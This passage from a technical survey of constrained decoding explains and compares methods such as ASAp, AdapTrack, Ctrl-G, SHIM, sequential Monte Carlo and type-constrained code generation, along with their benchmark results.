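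If the first sample in the five-bit example is 00000, the program records that half the probability was lost at each of the last four bits. It lowers the estimate for a first 0 to 1/16, which is the correct value, and the next sample starts with 0 with probability 1/17. If the first sample starts with 1, the estimate for 0 doesn't change, and the second sample is drawn with the same skew as the first.

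The estimates start too high and only fall towards the true values. Park and colleagues prove that they converge, provided that very long outputs have a negligible probability. In practice, convergence can be very slow. They drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, and on some problems the distribution barely improved. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares ASAp to drawing without replacement, because the method removes each error once it has found it. This works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* also describes ASAp as impractical, since it can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge.

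A better distribution also doesn't always lead to better answers. On one problem where ASAp converged quickly, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under masking. On another, where it converged slowly, 69 were correct, compared with 363 under masking, because masking's skew happened to favour the most likely answer.

ASAp is useful for generating many outputs from the same prompt, such as a large set of test cases. Its first output is no better than one produced by masking, and a new prompt changes the model's probabilities, so it has to start learning again.

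### Going back when a path turns out badly

AdapTrack keeps the same estimates but acts on them before the output is finished. Each time the mask removes some probability, the program updates its estimates for all earlier prefixes and may discard tokens it has already chosen. The more probability a path has lost, the more likely the program is to leave it.

In the PyTorch example, the model chose "matrix" with a probability of 60.46%. Once the mask has ruled out "rank", the corrected probability of "matrix" is only 0.55%. The program therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55 / 60.46, or about 0.9%. Otherwise, it goes back and picks a different first token, most likely the one that leads to linalg.matrix_rank. Overall, "matrix" is kept 0.55% of the time, which matches its corrected probability.

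The program also gives the correct probability in the five-bit example. After a first 0, the mask removes half the probability at the second bit, so the corrected probability of that 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the program keeps it two times out of three. The next three bits lower the corrected probability to 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17, and the program checks the 0 again each time. It therefore outputs 00000 with probability 1/17, even on the first sample.

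The result is exact here only because every continuation of a first 1 is valid. Li and colleagues' proof covers only the sequences that the program has explored, and the program still treats every continuation of the others as valid. A single sample can therefore remain somewhat skewed if several paths have dead ends that the program hasn't found.

Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on 419 functions whose names became longer in version 2 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The models mostly produced the old names, and a checker identified which names were valid. With the version 2 names, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 Coder gave the right function in 7.2% of cases without constraints, 18.4% with masking and 54.9% with AdapTrack. This test was designed to provoke the problem, but AdapTrack also helped on 1,000 GitHub files that use such functions, where the same model scored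 35.6% with masking and 49.3% with AdapTrack.

The gains were smaller for general programming, where the constraint was a type checker. AdapTrack raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5 Coder solved at the first attempt from 64.2% to 69.2% on one standard benchmark. In a few cases, another model did better with no constraint, apparently because the checker rejected some correct programs, a problem that better sampling can't fix.

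On the TensorFlow functions, AdapTrack called the model 20% more often than masking when the old names were valid and 60% more often when they weren't. AdapTrack kept most of its benefit when Li and colleagues let it go back only a few tokens. They also repeated Park and colleagues' experiments and found that ASAp, averaged over all 2,000 samples per problem, was no closer to the target distribution than masking, except on the five-bit task. AdapTrack was closer than both on average, but only very slightly closer than masking on the bit-vector problems.

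### Replacing the model with a simpler one

Both methods detect dead ends while the model writes. The alternative is to prepare an estimate in advance, as Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) do in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. Their method, Ctrl-G, uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to estimate how likely the output is to end up valid.

Such a model moves through a fixed set of hidden states. Its current state alone determines the probabilities of the current token and the next state. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) points out that this makes sums over future text feasible. A program can reuse the subtotals for one prefix for every other prefix in the same state.

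Ctrl-G also needs the constraint in the form of a finite automaton. It builds a table that gives the probability of a valid ending for every combination of text position, hidden state and automaton state. At the last position, the entry is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. Each earlier entry is a weighted average of the entries one step later. During generation, the program multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the table-based estimate of the probability that the text will satisfy the constraint if that token comes next. The hidden Markov model is used only for this estimate, so the fluency of the text still depends on the language model.

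Zhang and colleagues show the effect with a rule that a sentence must end with "in the park". Almost any text can still end that way until the last few tokens, so the mask changes nothing until it forces the phrase. In their example, masking attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Human raters also judged story passages that had to contain given phrases and stay within a word limit. Ctrl-G, with a 7-billion-parameter model, met both rules every time. GPT-4, which had the rules only in its prompt, met both in 59% of cases when continuing a story and 27% when filling a gap. Raters preferred GPT-4's text for continuing stories and Ctrl-G's for filling gaps. Newer models probably follow such instructions better than GPT-4, but prompting alone still wouldn't guarantee that they meet both rules.

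Ctrl-G guarantees valid output even if its estimates are poor, because it gives a weight of exactly zero to any token with no valid continuation. Poor estimates affect only which valid output it produces. Zhang and colleagues measured fluency and how often outputs met the constraints, rather than distance from the target distribution, so their results don't show how much skew remains.

Preparing Ctrl-G takes a lot of computation. For the story task, Zhang and colleagues drew 5 million samples from the language model and trained a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters. That model then works without retraining for any constraint that a finite automaton can express, but the time per token grows in proportion to the size of the automaton. Because Ctrl-G relies on finite automata, it can't directly handle grammars with unlimited nesting, such as SQL's.

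### Reading the parser's state

Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, learns to predict future validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token, rather than imitating the language model. A masking engine already tracks both states, and they carry information about how likely a valid ending is. For instance, an output with five open brackets has more ways to fail than one with none.

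To train SHIM, Özgü and colleagues let the language model write 1,000 completions per grammar without constraints. They replayed each one through the parser, recorded the states at every token, and labelled each record by whether the finished text was valid. They then fitted either a small neural network or a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a probability. Fitting took at most five minutes. During generation, the program multiplies the probability of each permitted token by SHIM's prediction and rescales the results. The mask stays in place, so every output is still valid.

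Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas. They measured the skew by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of an output's target probability to its probability under the method, and averages it over outputs drawn from the target. The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.47 for masking in the five-bit example. The table shows their results averaged over the 14 grammars.

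| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (SynCode) | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

SHIM reduced the divergence by more than three quarters at roughly the speed of masking. The logistic regression did at least as well as masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also faster on average, probably because its outputs were shorter. That would fit the overlong bracket strings that Nie and colleagues saw under masking. Without the parser and lexer states, most of the improvement disappeared.

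The results for SQL are less clear. Özgü and colleagues tested only four database questions. On three of them, the logistic regression was closer to the target than masking, though sometimes only slightly: the divergence fell from 0.418 to 0.327, from 0.082 to 0.030, and from 0.060 to 0.049. On the fourth, the only one that combined two tables, it rose from 0.251 to 0.375. SHIM took 4.8 seconds per query and masking took 3.9. ASAp averaged 80 seconds, even after Özgü and colleagues simplified one grammar for it. With the full grammar, a single sample took about 84 minutes.

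ASAp's poor divergence is partly due to the limit of 100 samples, since it may need thousands. Özgü and colleagues computed the divergence only over valid outputs that appeared in 1,000 free samples from the model, and rescaled every method's probabilities to that set. If a method puts too much probability on valid outputs that the model almost never writes, as masking does with matrix_power, the divergence misses most of the excess. The true skew could therefore be larger for every method in the table.

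SHIM also needs a model that sometimes produces valid outputs without constraints. When Z is 0.02, 1,000 unconstrained completions include about 20 valid ones to learn from, but for Qwen3's brackets they would almost certainly include none. SHIM must also be retrained for each new model or grammar, so it is poorly suited to agents whose tools change with every request. Each grammar in the tests seems to have come with a single prompt, so it is unclear whether a correction trained on one prompt would work as well on another with the same grammar.

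## How can comparing several partial outputs steer generation toward valid ends?

The methods so far write one output at a time and try to give each token the right probability. Sequential Monte Carlo writes several outputs at once with masking, then corrects the skew that masking introduces by weighting some outputs more than others. It can also use checks that are far too slow for a mask, such as running code.

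### Scoring unfinished text

Loula and colleagues call the scoring function for each rule or preference a potential. It gives a non-negative score to partial outputs as well as complete ones. For the working-day rule, it could give 1 to "2026-02-2" and 0 to "2026-02-3". If a text scores 0, every continuation of it must also score 0. If several potentials apply, the program multiplies their scores.

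Only the scores of complete outputs define the target distribution. The scores of partial outputs affect which ones the program continues, so rough guesses are good enough, as long as no text that could still succeed gets a score of 0.

A potential can come from almost anything that produces a number, including a type checker, a simulation, a test run of an unfinished program or a critique by another language model. These differ greatly in speed. Building a mask from test runs would require one for each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. If each run took 30 milliseconds, that would take over an hour for a single token of output. Loula and colleagues therefore use only the fast potentials in the mask. They use the slow ones to adjust the weights, which requires just one test per partial output.

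### Correcting the skew with weights

Importance sampling draws outputs from a distribution that is easy to sample, in this case masking. It then weights each output by how much more probable it should have been. Let s(w) be the score that the slow potentials give to output w, and F₁ to Fₙ the feasible masses along the way. Since masking divides P(w) by the product of these masses, the weight is

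weight(w) = P(w) × s(w) / masked(w) = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ × s(w).

The program already has the feasible masses from masking, so the correction takes almost no extra work.

In the five-bit example, 00000 has a weight of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and every string starting with 1 has a weight of 1. Masking produces 00000 half the time, so the weighted share of 00000 is (1/2 × 1/16) / (1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17, which matches its probability in the target distribution. The average weight, 1/32 + 1/2 = 17/32, equals Z.

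To return a single answer, the program picks one of its outputs at random in proportion to their weights. The answer follows the target distribution only approximately, because the program has drawn only a few outputs. If it draws ten, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all of them are 00000, and weighting can't add a string that was never drawn. Loula and colleagues note that the number of outputs needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and masked distributions.

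### Extend, reweight, resample

Importance sampling uses the weights only once the outputs are complete. If a program crashes on its second line, the model still writes the other twenty. Sequential Monte Carlo acts earlier. It keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, known as particles, which start out empty with a weight of 1. It then repeats three steps until every particle is complete:

1. **Extend.** The model adds a token to each unfinished particle, subject to the mask.
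2. **Reweight.** The program multiplies the particle's weight by the feasible mass at that step, and by its new score from the slow potentials divided by its old one.
3. **Resample.** The program draws a new set of particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. All the new particles get the same weight.

A particle with a weight of 0 disappears, while one with a large weight is likely to be copied several times. The copies then diverge because the model picks tokens at random. The score ratios in the second step multiply out to the final score, so a misleading score halfway through doesn't change the target.

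If a program resamples many particles after every bit of the five-bit example, the share that starts with 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17. AdapTrack uses these same corrected probabilities to decide whether to go back.

Frequent resampling leaves few distinct outputs, because copies share the same beginning. Loula and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of the number of particles. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For ten particles, it is 10 if the weights are equal and 1 if one particle has all the weight.

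The steps can also be longer than one token. For Python, Loula and colleagues let each particle finish a line before reweighting it, because a partial line of code usually can't run.

### Results on four tasks

Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, each with a different slow check.

| Task | Mask | Slow check |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal in a formal language | the language's syntax | simulate a correct plan and see whether it meets the goal |
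| Writing a drug-like molecule as text | the notation's syntax | a validator for unfinished molecules |
| Writing Python for data science | none | run the finished statements on a test case and look for errors |
| Turning a question into an SQL query | SQL syntax and existing column names | see whether each column belongs to the tables in the query |

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for Python and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models for the other tasks, with ten particles. The results below are the share of correct answers, except for molecules, where they are average drug-likeness on a standard scale from 0 to 1. "Correction" means weighting by the feasible masses. The Python task had no mask, so only three of the methods apply.

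| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, correction and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask and slow check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, slow check and correction | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Full method | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

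The slow checks helped a lot on every task except SQL. Correcting masking's skew helped much less, adding about four percentage points on SQL and nothing on goals. Loula and colleagues therefore suggest that the skew may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

How much resampling helped depended on the task. For goals, it raised accuracy from 8% to 40% without any slow check, and adding the simulation then made little difference. For molecules, it helped only when combined with the validator. For SQL, it made no difference.

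The full method outperformed the other methods that use ten outputs, which are the fairest comparison because the first row describes only one. In three of the four tasks, it did at least as well with five particles as importance sampling did with fifty. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Ten particles also need about ten times as much model computation as one, though a GPU can do much of it in parallel.

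The Python result depended on a check that ran the code on the test case supplied with each problem, so a developer without a suitable test input couldn't use the check. The final score also depended on the supplied tests, though the check revealed only crashes, not wrong answers.

### Does a closer match to the target mean better answers?

Loula and colleagues argue that their gains come from approximating the target distribution more closely. They ran each method that used the slow check 100 times on one representative problem per task and estimated its divergence from the target. Without the correction, outputs were significantly further from the target in all four tasks. Resampling brought them closer for Python and goals, two of the tasks where it also improved the results.

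Scores and closeness to the target don't always improve together. For molecules, resampling raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577 without a significant change in divergence. For goals, the correction brought outputs closer to the target but didn't make them more accurate. One problem per task is also limited evidence for a general claim.

In a second test, on all the problems, Loula and colleagues added up the weights of outputs with the same meaning and measured how well the totals predicted which answers were good. The correlation rose from 0.22 with only the mask and the correction to 0.83 with the full method for molecules, and from 0.14 to 0.79 for goals. For SQL, it was about 0.8 with every method. For Python, it was only 0.37 even with the full method, so a large weight is a weak sign of a good answer there.

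### Testing only the tokens that come up

Even a moderately fast check becomes slow when masking has to apply it to every token in the vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues avoid most of these checks with adaptive weighted rejection sampling. The program draws a token from the model's probabilities and checks only that token. If the token is invalid, the program removes it and draws again from the rest. The first valid token has exactly the same distribution as under masking.

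Sequential Monte Carlo also needs the feasible mass, which the program can't add up without testing every token. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it from the rejections. After finding a valid token, the program continues drawing until it finds a valid one again, which may be the same token. The estimate is

F̂ = (1 − r) / (n + 1),

where r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds.

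After a first 0 in the five-bit example, only another 0 is valid, so the true feasible mass is 1/2. With probability 1/4, both rounds draw 0 immediately and the estimate is 1. With probability 1/4, only the second round draws a 1 first, and the estimate is 1/2. With probability 1/2, the first round draws a 1 and removes it, so the second can only draw 0 and the estimate is (1 − 1/2) / 2 = 1/4. The average estimate is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, which matches the true mass. Individual estimates can be far from the true value, but sequential Monte Carlo remains sound as long as they are correct on average.

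Lipkin and colleagues compared drawing tokens one by one with full masking on text patterns too complex for a finite automaton. Full masking took 6.91 seconds per string because it used a general-purpose checker that had to test the entire vocabulary at each step. Drawing tokens one by one took 0.13 seconds, about 50 times faster, because the program typically tested only two or three tokens per step. Optimised grammar engines are much faster than the general-purpose checker, so the method is mainly useful for rules those engines can't handle.

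They also tested the method on five tasks, using 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Each cell gives the result, then the seconds per problem.

| Method | SQL | JSON | Goals | Molecules | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.530 / 0.8 | 0.683 / 2.4 | 0.032 / 1.1 | 0.150 / 0.5 | 0.570 / 0.1 |
| One output, invalid tokens rejected | 0.569 / 1.1 | 0.781 / 3.8 | 0.180 / 0.8 | 0.568 / 0.6 | 0.993 / 0.1 |
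| Ten outputs, checked at the end | 0.600 / 2.8 | 0.845 / 6.2 | 0.205 / 4.6 | 0.539 / 2.0 | 0.781 / 0.3 |
| Ten particles, checked after each token | 0.596 / 2.9 | 0.866 / 6.3 | 0.479 / 3.2 | 0.549 / 2.0 | 0.796 / 0.2 |
| Five particles, invalid tokens rejected | 0.608 / 5.3 | 0.903 / 10.5 | 0.528 / 2.6 | 0.568 / 1.5 | 0.990 / 0.4 |

Using several particles is worth the extra time in only some of these tasks. For molecules and patterns, a single particle did as well as five weighted ones. The checks in those two tasks allow a prefix only if it can be completed, so a single particle can't reach a dead end. For JSON and goals, the checks miss some dead ends, and comparing particles helped a lot.

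At the settings in the table, Lipkin and colleagues' method was slower than earlier sequential Monte Carlo for SQL, JSON and patterns, and its small advantage in SQL accuracy is within the margin of error. They describe it as faster and more accurate in every task, which may be true when each method uses its best number of particles.

### Revising a complete output

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* uses another classical technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program first generates one valid output by masking. It then repeatedly cuts the output at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest under the mask, and decides whether to keep the new version. It moves from output w to proposal w′ with probability

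min(1, P(w′) × q(w | w′) / (P(w) × q(w′ | w))),

where q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ when the current output is w. Z would appear both above and below the line, so it cancels out and the program never has to compute it.

The simplest variant, Restart, always rewrites the whole output, so the ratio is the new output's importance weight divided by the old one's. In the five-bit example, the program always accepts a move from 00000 to a string starting with 1, but accepts the reverse only one time in sixteen. The probability that the current output is 00000 starts at 50% and falls to 27% after one step, 10% after three, and almost exactly 1/17 after ten.

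The program can stop at any time with a valid output, and on average each further step brings the distribution closer to the target. But ten steps with Restart require eleven complete generations for one answer. The steps within a chain must also run one after another, whereas particles can run in parallel.

The paper tests this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Park and colleagues' 36 problems. After ten steps with Restart, the measured divergence from the target was 5.1 times lower than under plain masking. It was 2.4 times lower than under plain masking when the program preferred to cut where the model was uncertain, and 2.1 times lower when every cutting point was equally likely. These factors are only a rough guide, because the measure adds a constant to every method's true divergence.

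A second experiment tested the samples in fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. The model wrote 100 starting files each for the database SQLite and an XML parser, and a standard fuzzing tool mutated them for an hour. Fuzzing reached 28.3% of SQLite's code branches from masked samples, 29.9% from ASAp's samples, and 33.7% from samples produced by ten Markov chain steps weighted toward uncertain cutting points. For the XML parser, the figures were 10.7%, 11.1% and 12.8%.

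Among the three Markov chain variants, however, the ones closer to the target distribution covered slightly less of SQLite's code. The paper suggests that rewriting parts of an output produces similar versions of it, which are useful for fuzzing. The experiments used only one model, with one prompt per program. Still, the target distribution reflects what the model would naturally write, which isn't necessarily the most useful set of test files.

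### Learning which beginnings are promising

In sequential Monte Carlo, a function that scores partial outputs to steer the particles is also called a twist function. For a hard constraint, the ideal twist function is future validity. Loula and colleagues write their scoring functions by hand.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains a model to provide the scores. Its method, contrastive twist learning, draws on density-ratio estimation, which estimates how much more likely a text is under one distribution than another. This suits the problem because a prefix's probability under the target distribution, divided by its probability under the model, is proportional to its future validity.

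Loula and colleagues and Lipkin and colleagues both describe training a twist function as computationally demanding, and the former add that each problem needs its own training. A learned twist function makes most sense for a fixed constraint that a system applies many times, or for one where nobody can write a useful score by hand. The 2024 paper also uses sequential Monte Carlo to measure other methods. The sequential Monte Carlo weights give lower and upper bounds on Z, which show how far a method's outputs are from the target. The upper bound needs at least one exact sample from the target.

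### Models that fill in blanks in any order

All these methods are designed for text generated from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks, predict a probability distribution for every blank at once, fill in a few, and then predict the rest again. Filling several blanks per step can make them faster, but the model picks those tokens independently, so they may not fit together.

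An ordinary parser can't check such a text, because it needs a prefix without gaps. An earlier method checks whether any text could fill the gaps, but ignores how long they are. Yitong Zhang, Yongmin Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, give the example of a C loop that reads "for (", then one blank, then ")". The loop needs two semicolons between the brackets, and one blank usually can't hold both, but the earlier method still accepts the text.

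LAVE tests each token the model proposes by sampling completions. The program takes the text up to the last filled position and fills its remaining blanks ten times, using probabilities the model has already computed. A parser then checks the ten results. If at least one is a completable prefix, the program accepts the token, because it has an example of how the text could continue. Otherwise, it rejects the token and the model proposes another.

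An accepted token therefore always leaves some valid continuation, but the program can reject a good token if none of its ten samples can be completed. To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues blanked out about a fifth of the tokens in the beginnings of correct C++ programs. At least one of ten samples was a completable prefix in 98.1% of cases for the model Dream-7B and 97.3% for LLaDA-8B. A weaker model or a harder grammar might need more samples.

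After five rejections in a row, the program replaces the text so far with the last version that had no gaps and passed the check. If there were no gaps to fill, it also adds one token that the parser allows.

The table shows how often Dream-7B's first attempt was valid, and how often it was correct.

| Method | JSON: valid / correct | C++: valid / correct |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 86.8% / 49.8% | 76.2% / 25.6% |
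| Mask, forced to write left to right | 96.8% / 52.9% | 83.1% / 26.5% |
| Earlier method, ignoring gap length | 94.9% / 51.5% | 87.6% / 29.1% |
| LAVE | 99.0% / 54.4% | 96.0% / 33.5% |

LAVE gave the highest rate of valid first attempts for all four models and five formats that Zhang and colleagues tested. Correctness improved less consistently. For a diffusion model trained specifically on code, it rose only from 37.2% to 38.1% in C++. The remaining invalid outputs had all reached the 256-token limit, which the check doesn't account for.

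Zhang and colleagues call the extra running time negligible in most settings. It averaged 3% for JSON and 7% for Go, but about 27% for C++, and with the code model it was 65%. For molecules, LAVE was faster than unconstrained generation, probably because it stopped the models from adding explanations.

The constraint matters most when the model fills many blanks at once. When Dream-7B generated 256 tokens in 32 steps, LAVE raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 21.0% to 91.7% and the share of correct answers from 7.4% to 32.2%. With one token per step, 97.4% of outputs were valid without any constraint, and LAVE didn't change the share of correct answers.

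LAVE doesn't try to preserve the model's relative probabilities. A decoder by Dang and Ermon (2026) comes closer to preserving them for constraints that a finite automaton can express. At each step, it draws a complete valid text with probability exactly proportional to the model's current predictions, then keeps only the few tokens due at that step. Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026), in *Twist, Don't Tilt*, prove that the final texts can still be skewed, because the model changes its predictions after every step.

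Their example is a three-letter text in which any number of a's, possibly none, must be followed by one or more b's. The last letter is already b, and the model fills the second position before the first. It assigns a and b equal probability in both positions. If the second letter is a, the first must also be a, which has a probability of 0.5. If the second is b, the first can be either letter, for a total probability of 1. The decoder therefore picks a for the second letter with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3. After that a is placed, however, the model raises the probability of a in the first position to 0.9. The correct probability of picking a for the second letter was therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 9/19, or about 47%.

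Thimmaiah and colleagues correct this with TWISTER, a sequential Monte Carlo method that multiplies each particle's weight by the ratio of its new estimated chance of a valid ending to the old one. In the example, the weights are 0.9 / 0.5 = 9/5 for a and 1 for b. The weighted chances are 1/3 × 9/5 = 3/5 for a and 2/3 for b, which rescale to 9/19 and 10/19. The model must make new predictions for the next step anyway, so the correction adds no model runs per particle.

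However, each particle needs its own runs. On 94 JSON schemas, the base version of Dream-7B took an average of 22 seconds per output with Dang and Ermon's decoder and 42 seconds with TWISTER and four particles. With each method, 98% of outputs followed the schema. The test measured validity, which TWISTER isn't designed to improve, and didn't measure whether the less skewed outputs contained more correct answers.

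## Does forcing code to pass a type checker produce better programs?

In a typed programming language, every value has a type, such as number or string (a piece of text). The compiler, which checks code and translates it into runnable form, rejects any program that uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow. A syntax mask can't prevent such errors, because `parseInt(num)` is syntactically valid even when `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string. The experiments in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* used TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

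*TyFlow* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) traces the problem to training on plain text, which leaves most type rules unstated. For example, a Java function may return `list.get(i)`, but the text doesn't show that Java converts the result from one integer type to another. To use a variable correctly, a model must also account for its declaration, which may be far back in the code.

Type-constrained decoding applies the idea of masking to these rules. It rejects any token after which no continuation would give a program that type-checks.

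### Can an unfinished expression still get the right type?

The 2025 paper illustrates the method with a function that checks whether a text is a whole number. The model has written `const num = Number(text);` and then `return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num`. The first statement makes `num` a number, but `parseInt` expects a string. Ending the argument here would cause a type error, but the model can still complete the code correctly.

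Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B continued `num` with `, 10)`, which ends the argument too early, and the program didn't compile. A syntax mask would have allowed this, as well as `ber`, which turns `num` into the undeclared name `number`, and `()`, which calls a number as if it were a function. The continuation `.toString()` is valid because it converts the number to a string.

The paper's checker is a prefix automaton. Like the automata that enforce regular expressions, it reads text character by character and moves between states. But its states also record the declared variables and their types, so it creates states as it reads instead of listing them in advance. It is built so that every state it can reach has a path to a complete, valid program. A prefix can therefore be completed if the automaton is still in at least one state after reading it.

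The automaton can be in several states at once. If a program has declared a number `x` and a string `xy`, an expression that so far reads "x" could become either. The checker collects the types that the current expression could have, then searches for a way to get from one of them to the required type. The search runs on a graph whose nodes are types and whose arrows are operations, such as adding a number or calling a function. For `num`, it goes as follows:

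1. The current type is number and the required type is string, so the search tries the operations available on a number.
2. Adding another number gives a number again. The search has already visited that type, so it ignores this arrow.
3. The member `.toString` is a function that takes no input and returns a string.
4. Calling that function gives a string, so the search succeeds.

The automaton therefore permits `.toString` and rejects `, 10)`. With this constraint, CodeLlama wrote `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

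The search needs a limit because some operations lead to ever more complex types. In TypeScript, for example, each function has a member that is a function returning the original one, and that function has such a member too. The search therefore skips types that are more deeply nested than both the current and the required type, unless they contain a basic type it hasn't seen yet. It may miss a valid route, so the checker is sound but not complete. Nagy and colleagues also limit the size of types in their TypeScript check, but they made the opposite choice and accept programs whose types are too large to examine. They found no such types in the code their models wrote.

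The automaton also enforces rules about whole functions. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function that was supposed to return a number but did so only inside a loop, which might never run. The automaton didn't let the function end there, and the model added `return 1;` after the loop.

Testing every token in the vocabulary this way exceeded a five-minute limit on every task in the paper, so the decoder checks only the tokens it draws, as Lipkin and colleagues' method does. With the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the first token drawn was valid in 99.4% of cases. The median time per program still rose by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other.

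### Constraining only the programs that failed

The paper tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with tests. The models wrote functions from descriptions, translated functions from Python, and repaired programs that hadn't compiled.

The checker covers only part of TypeScript. It doesn't support user-defined classes, most imports, or functions used before they're defined. To imitate a checker for the full language, the model first wrote each program without the constraint, then wrote a new one under the constraint only if the first didn't compile.

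For functions written from descriptions, forcing code to pass the type checker reduced the number of programs with compile errors from 292 to 94 out of 3,816 on HumanEval, and from 248 to 117 out of 2,304 on MBPP. Averaged over the six models, a perfect syntax constraint would have removed only about 9% of the original compile errors on HumanEval and 5% on MBPP. Most of the errors that remained after type checking came from programs the model never finished writing. In one, the checker blocked CodeLlama from using a sorting function on a number. The model wrote `.toString` instead, then kept adding operations to the same expression until it reached the generation limit.

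The number of programs that passed all their tests rose less. The average relative increase was 3.5% for writing functions, 5.0% for translation and 37% for repair. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, the share of correct HumanEval functions rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Repair scores started much lower, and CodeLlama's rose from 17.5% to 27.4% on the same benchmark.

With this design, however, the constraint could not have lowered the score, because the constrained method replaced only programs that didn't compile, and those would have failed their tests anyway. It also got a second attempt that the unconstrained baseline didn't get.

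A second attempt without the constraint might have helped too. On HumanEval, Gemma 2 2B's constrained attempts turned about 7 of its 103 failed programs into correct ones. If unconstrained second attempts had succeeded as often as the model's first attempts did, about 30 would have been correct. For Qwen2.5 32B, constrained attempts corrected about 14 of 17 failed programs, and the same estimate for unconstrained attempts is about 14. These estimates are too high, because compile errors are probably more common on hard tasks. But without a test of unconstrained second attempts, the results don't show how much of the gain came from the constraint.

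### Constraining every program

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same checker on the same six models but applied it to every program from the first token. They ran each HumanEval task ten times per method at three temperatures. Temperature controls how random token choice is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to their unadjusted probabilities. They also tested the weakest and strongest models on MBPP, for a total of about 104,000 programs.

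Unconstrained generation produced more correct programs in every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. At temperature 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B passed all the tests on 72.3% of HumanEval tasks with the constraint and 82.3% without it. On MBPP, it scored 70.1% with the constraint and 79.5% without it. Gemma 2 2B scored 32.0% on HumanEval with the constraint and 35.7% without it.

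The table compares the two studies on HumanEval at temperature 1, the setting they share. It shows the percentage of programs that passed all tests.

| Model | 2025: free | 2025: constrained only after failure | 2026: free | 2026: always constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
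| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |

The scores without constraints are close, so the studies disagree mainly because they used the checker differently. Both limited each program to 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens and counted any program that reached either limit as a failure. In the 2025 study, a timeout could affect only tasks that the model had already failed, while in Biagiola and colleagues' study it could also affect tasks that the model would have solved by itself.

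A checker that accepted every valid program would not have caused such a loss. Masking never makes a permitted output less likely, so every correct program would be at least as likely as before, and the share of correct programs could fall only because of time limits or software faults. But the checker used could have lowered the share by rejecting valid programs.

The results for Qwen2.5 32B suggest that all of these contributed. At temperature 0.1, only 90.9% of its constrained HumanEval programs compiled, compared with 98.1% of its unconstrained ones. The model reached the token or time limit in 3.5% of constrained runs and almost never in unconstrained ones. Biagiola and colleagues also mention that the checker sometimes crashed, and that the crash rate fell by about three percentage points after they retrained the model. Part of the loss therefore comes from this particular implementation.

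Even a perfect type checker could have raised the share of correct programs here by at most 1.9 percentage points, because 98.1% of the programs generated without constraints already compiled. Weaker models had more to gain. At temperature 1, for example, 16.7% of Gemma 2 2B's unconstrained programs didn't compile.

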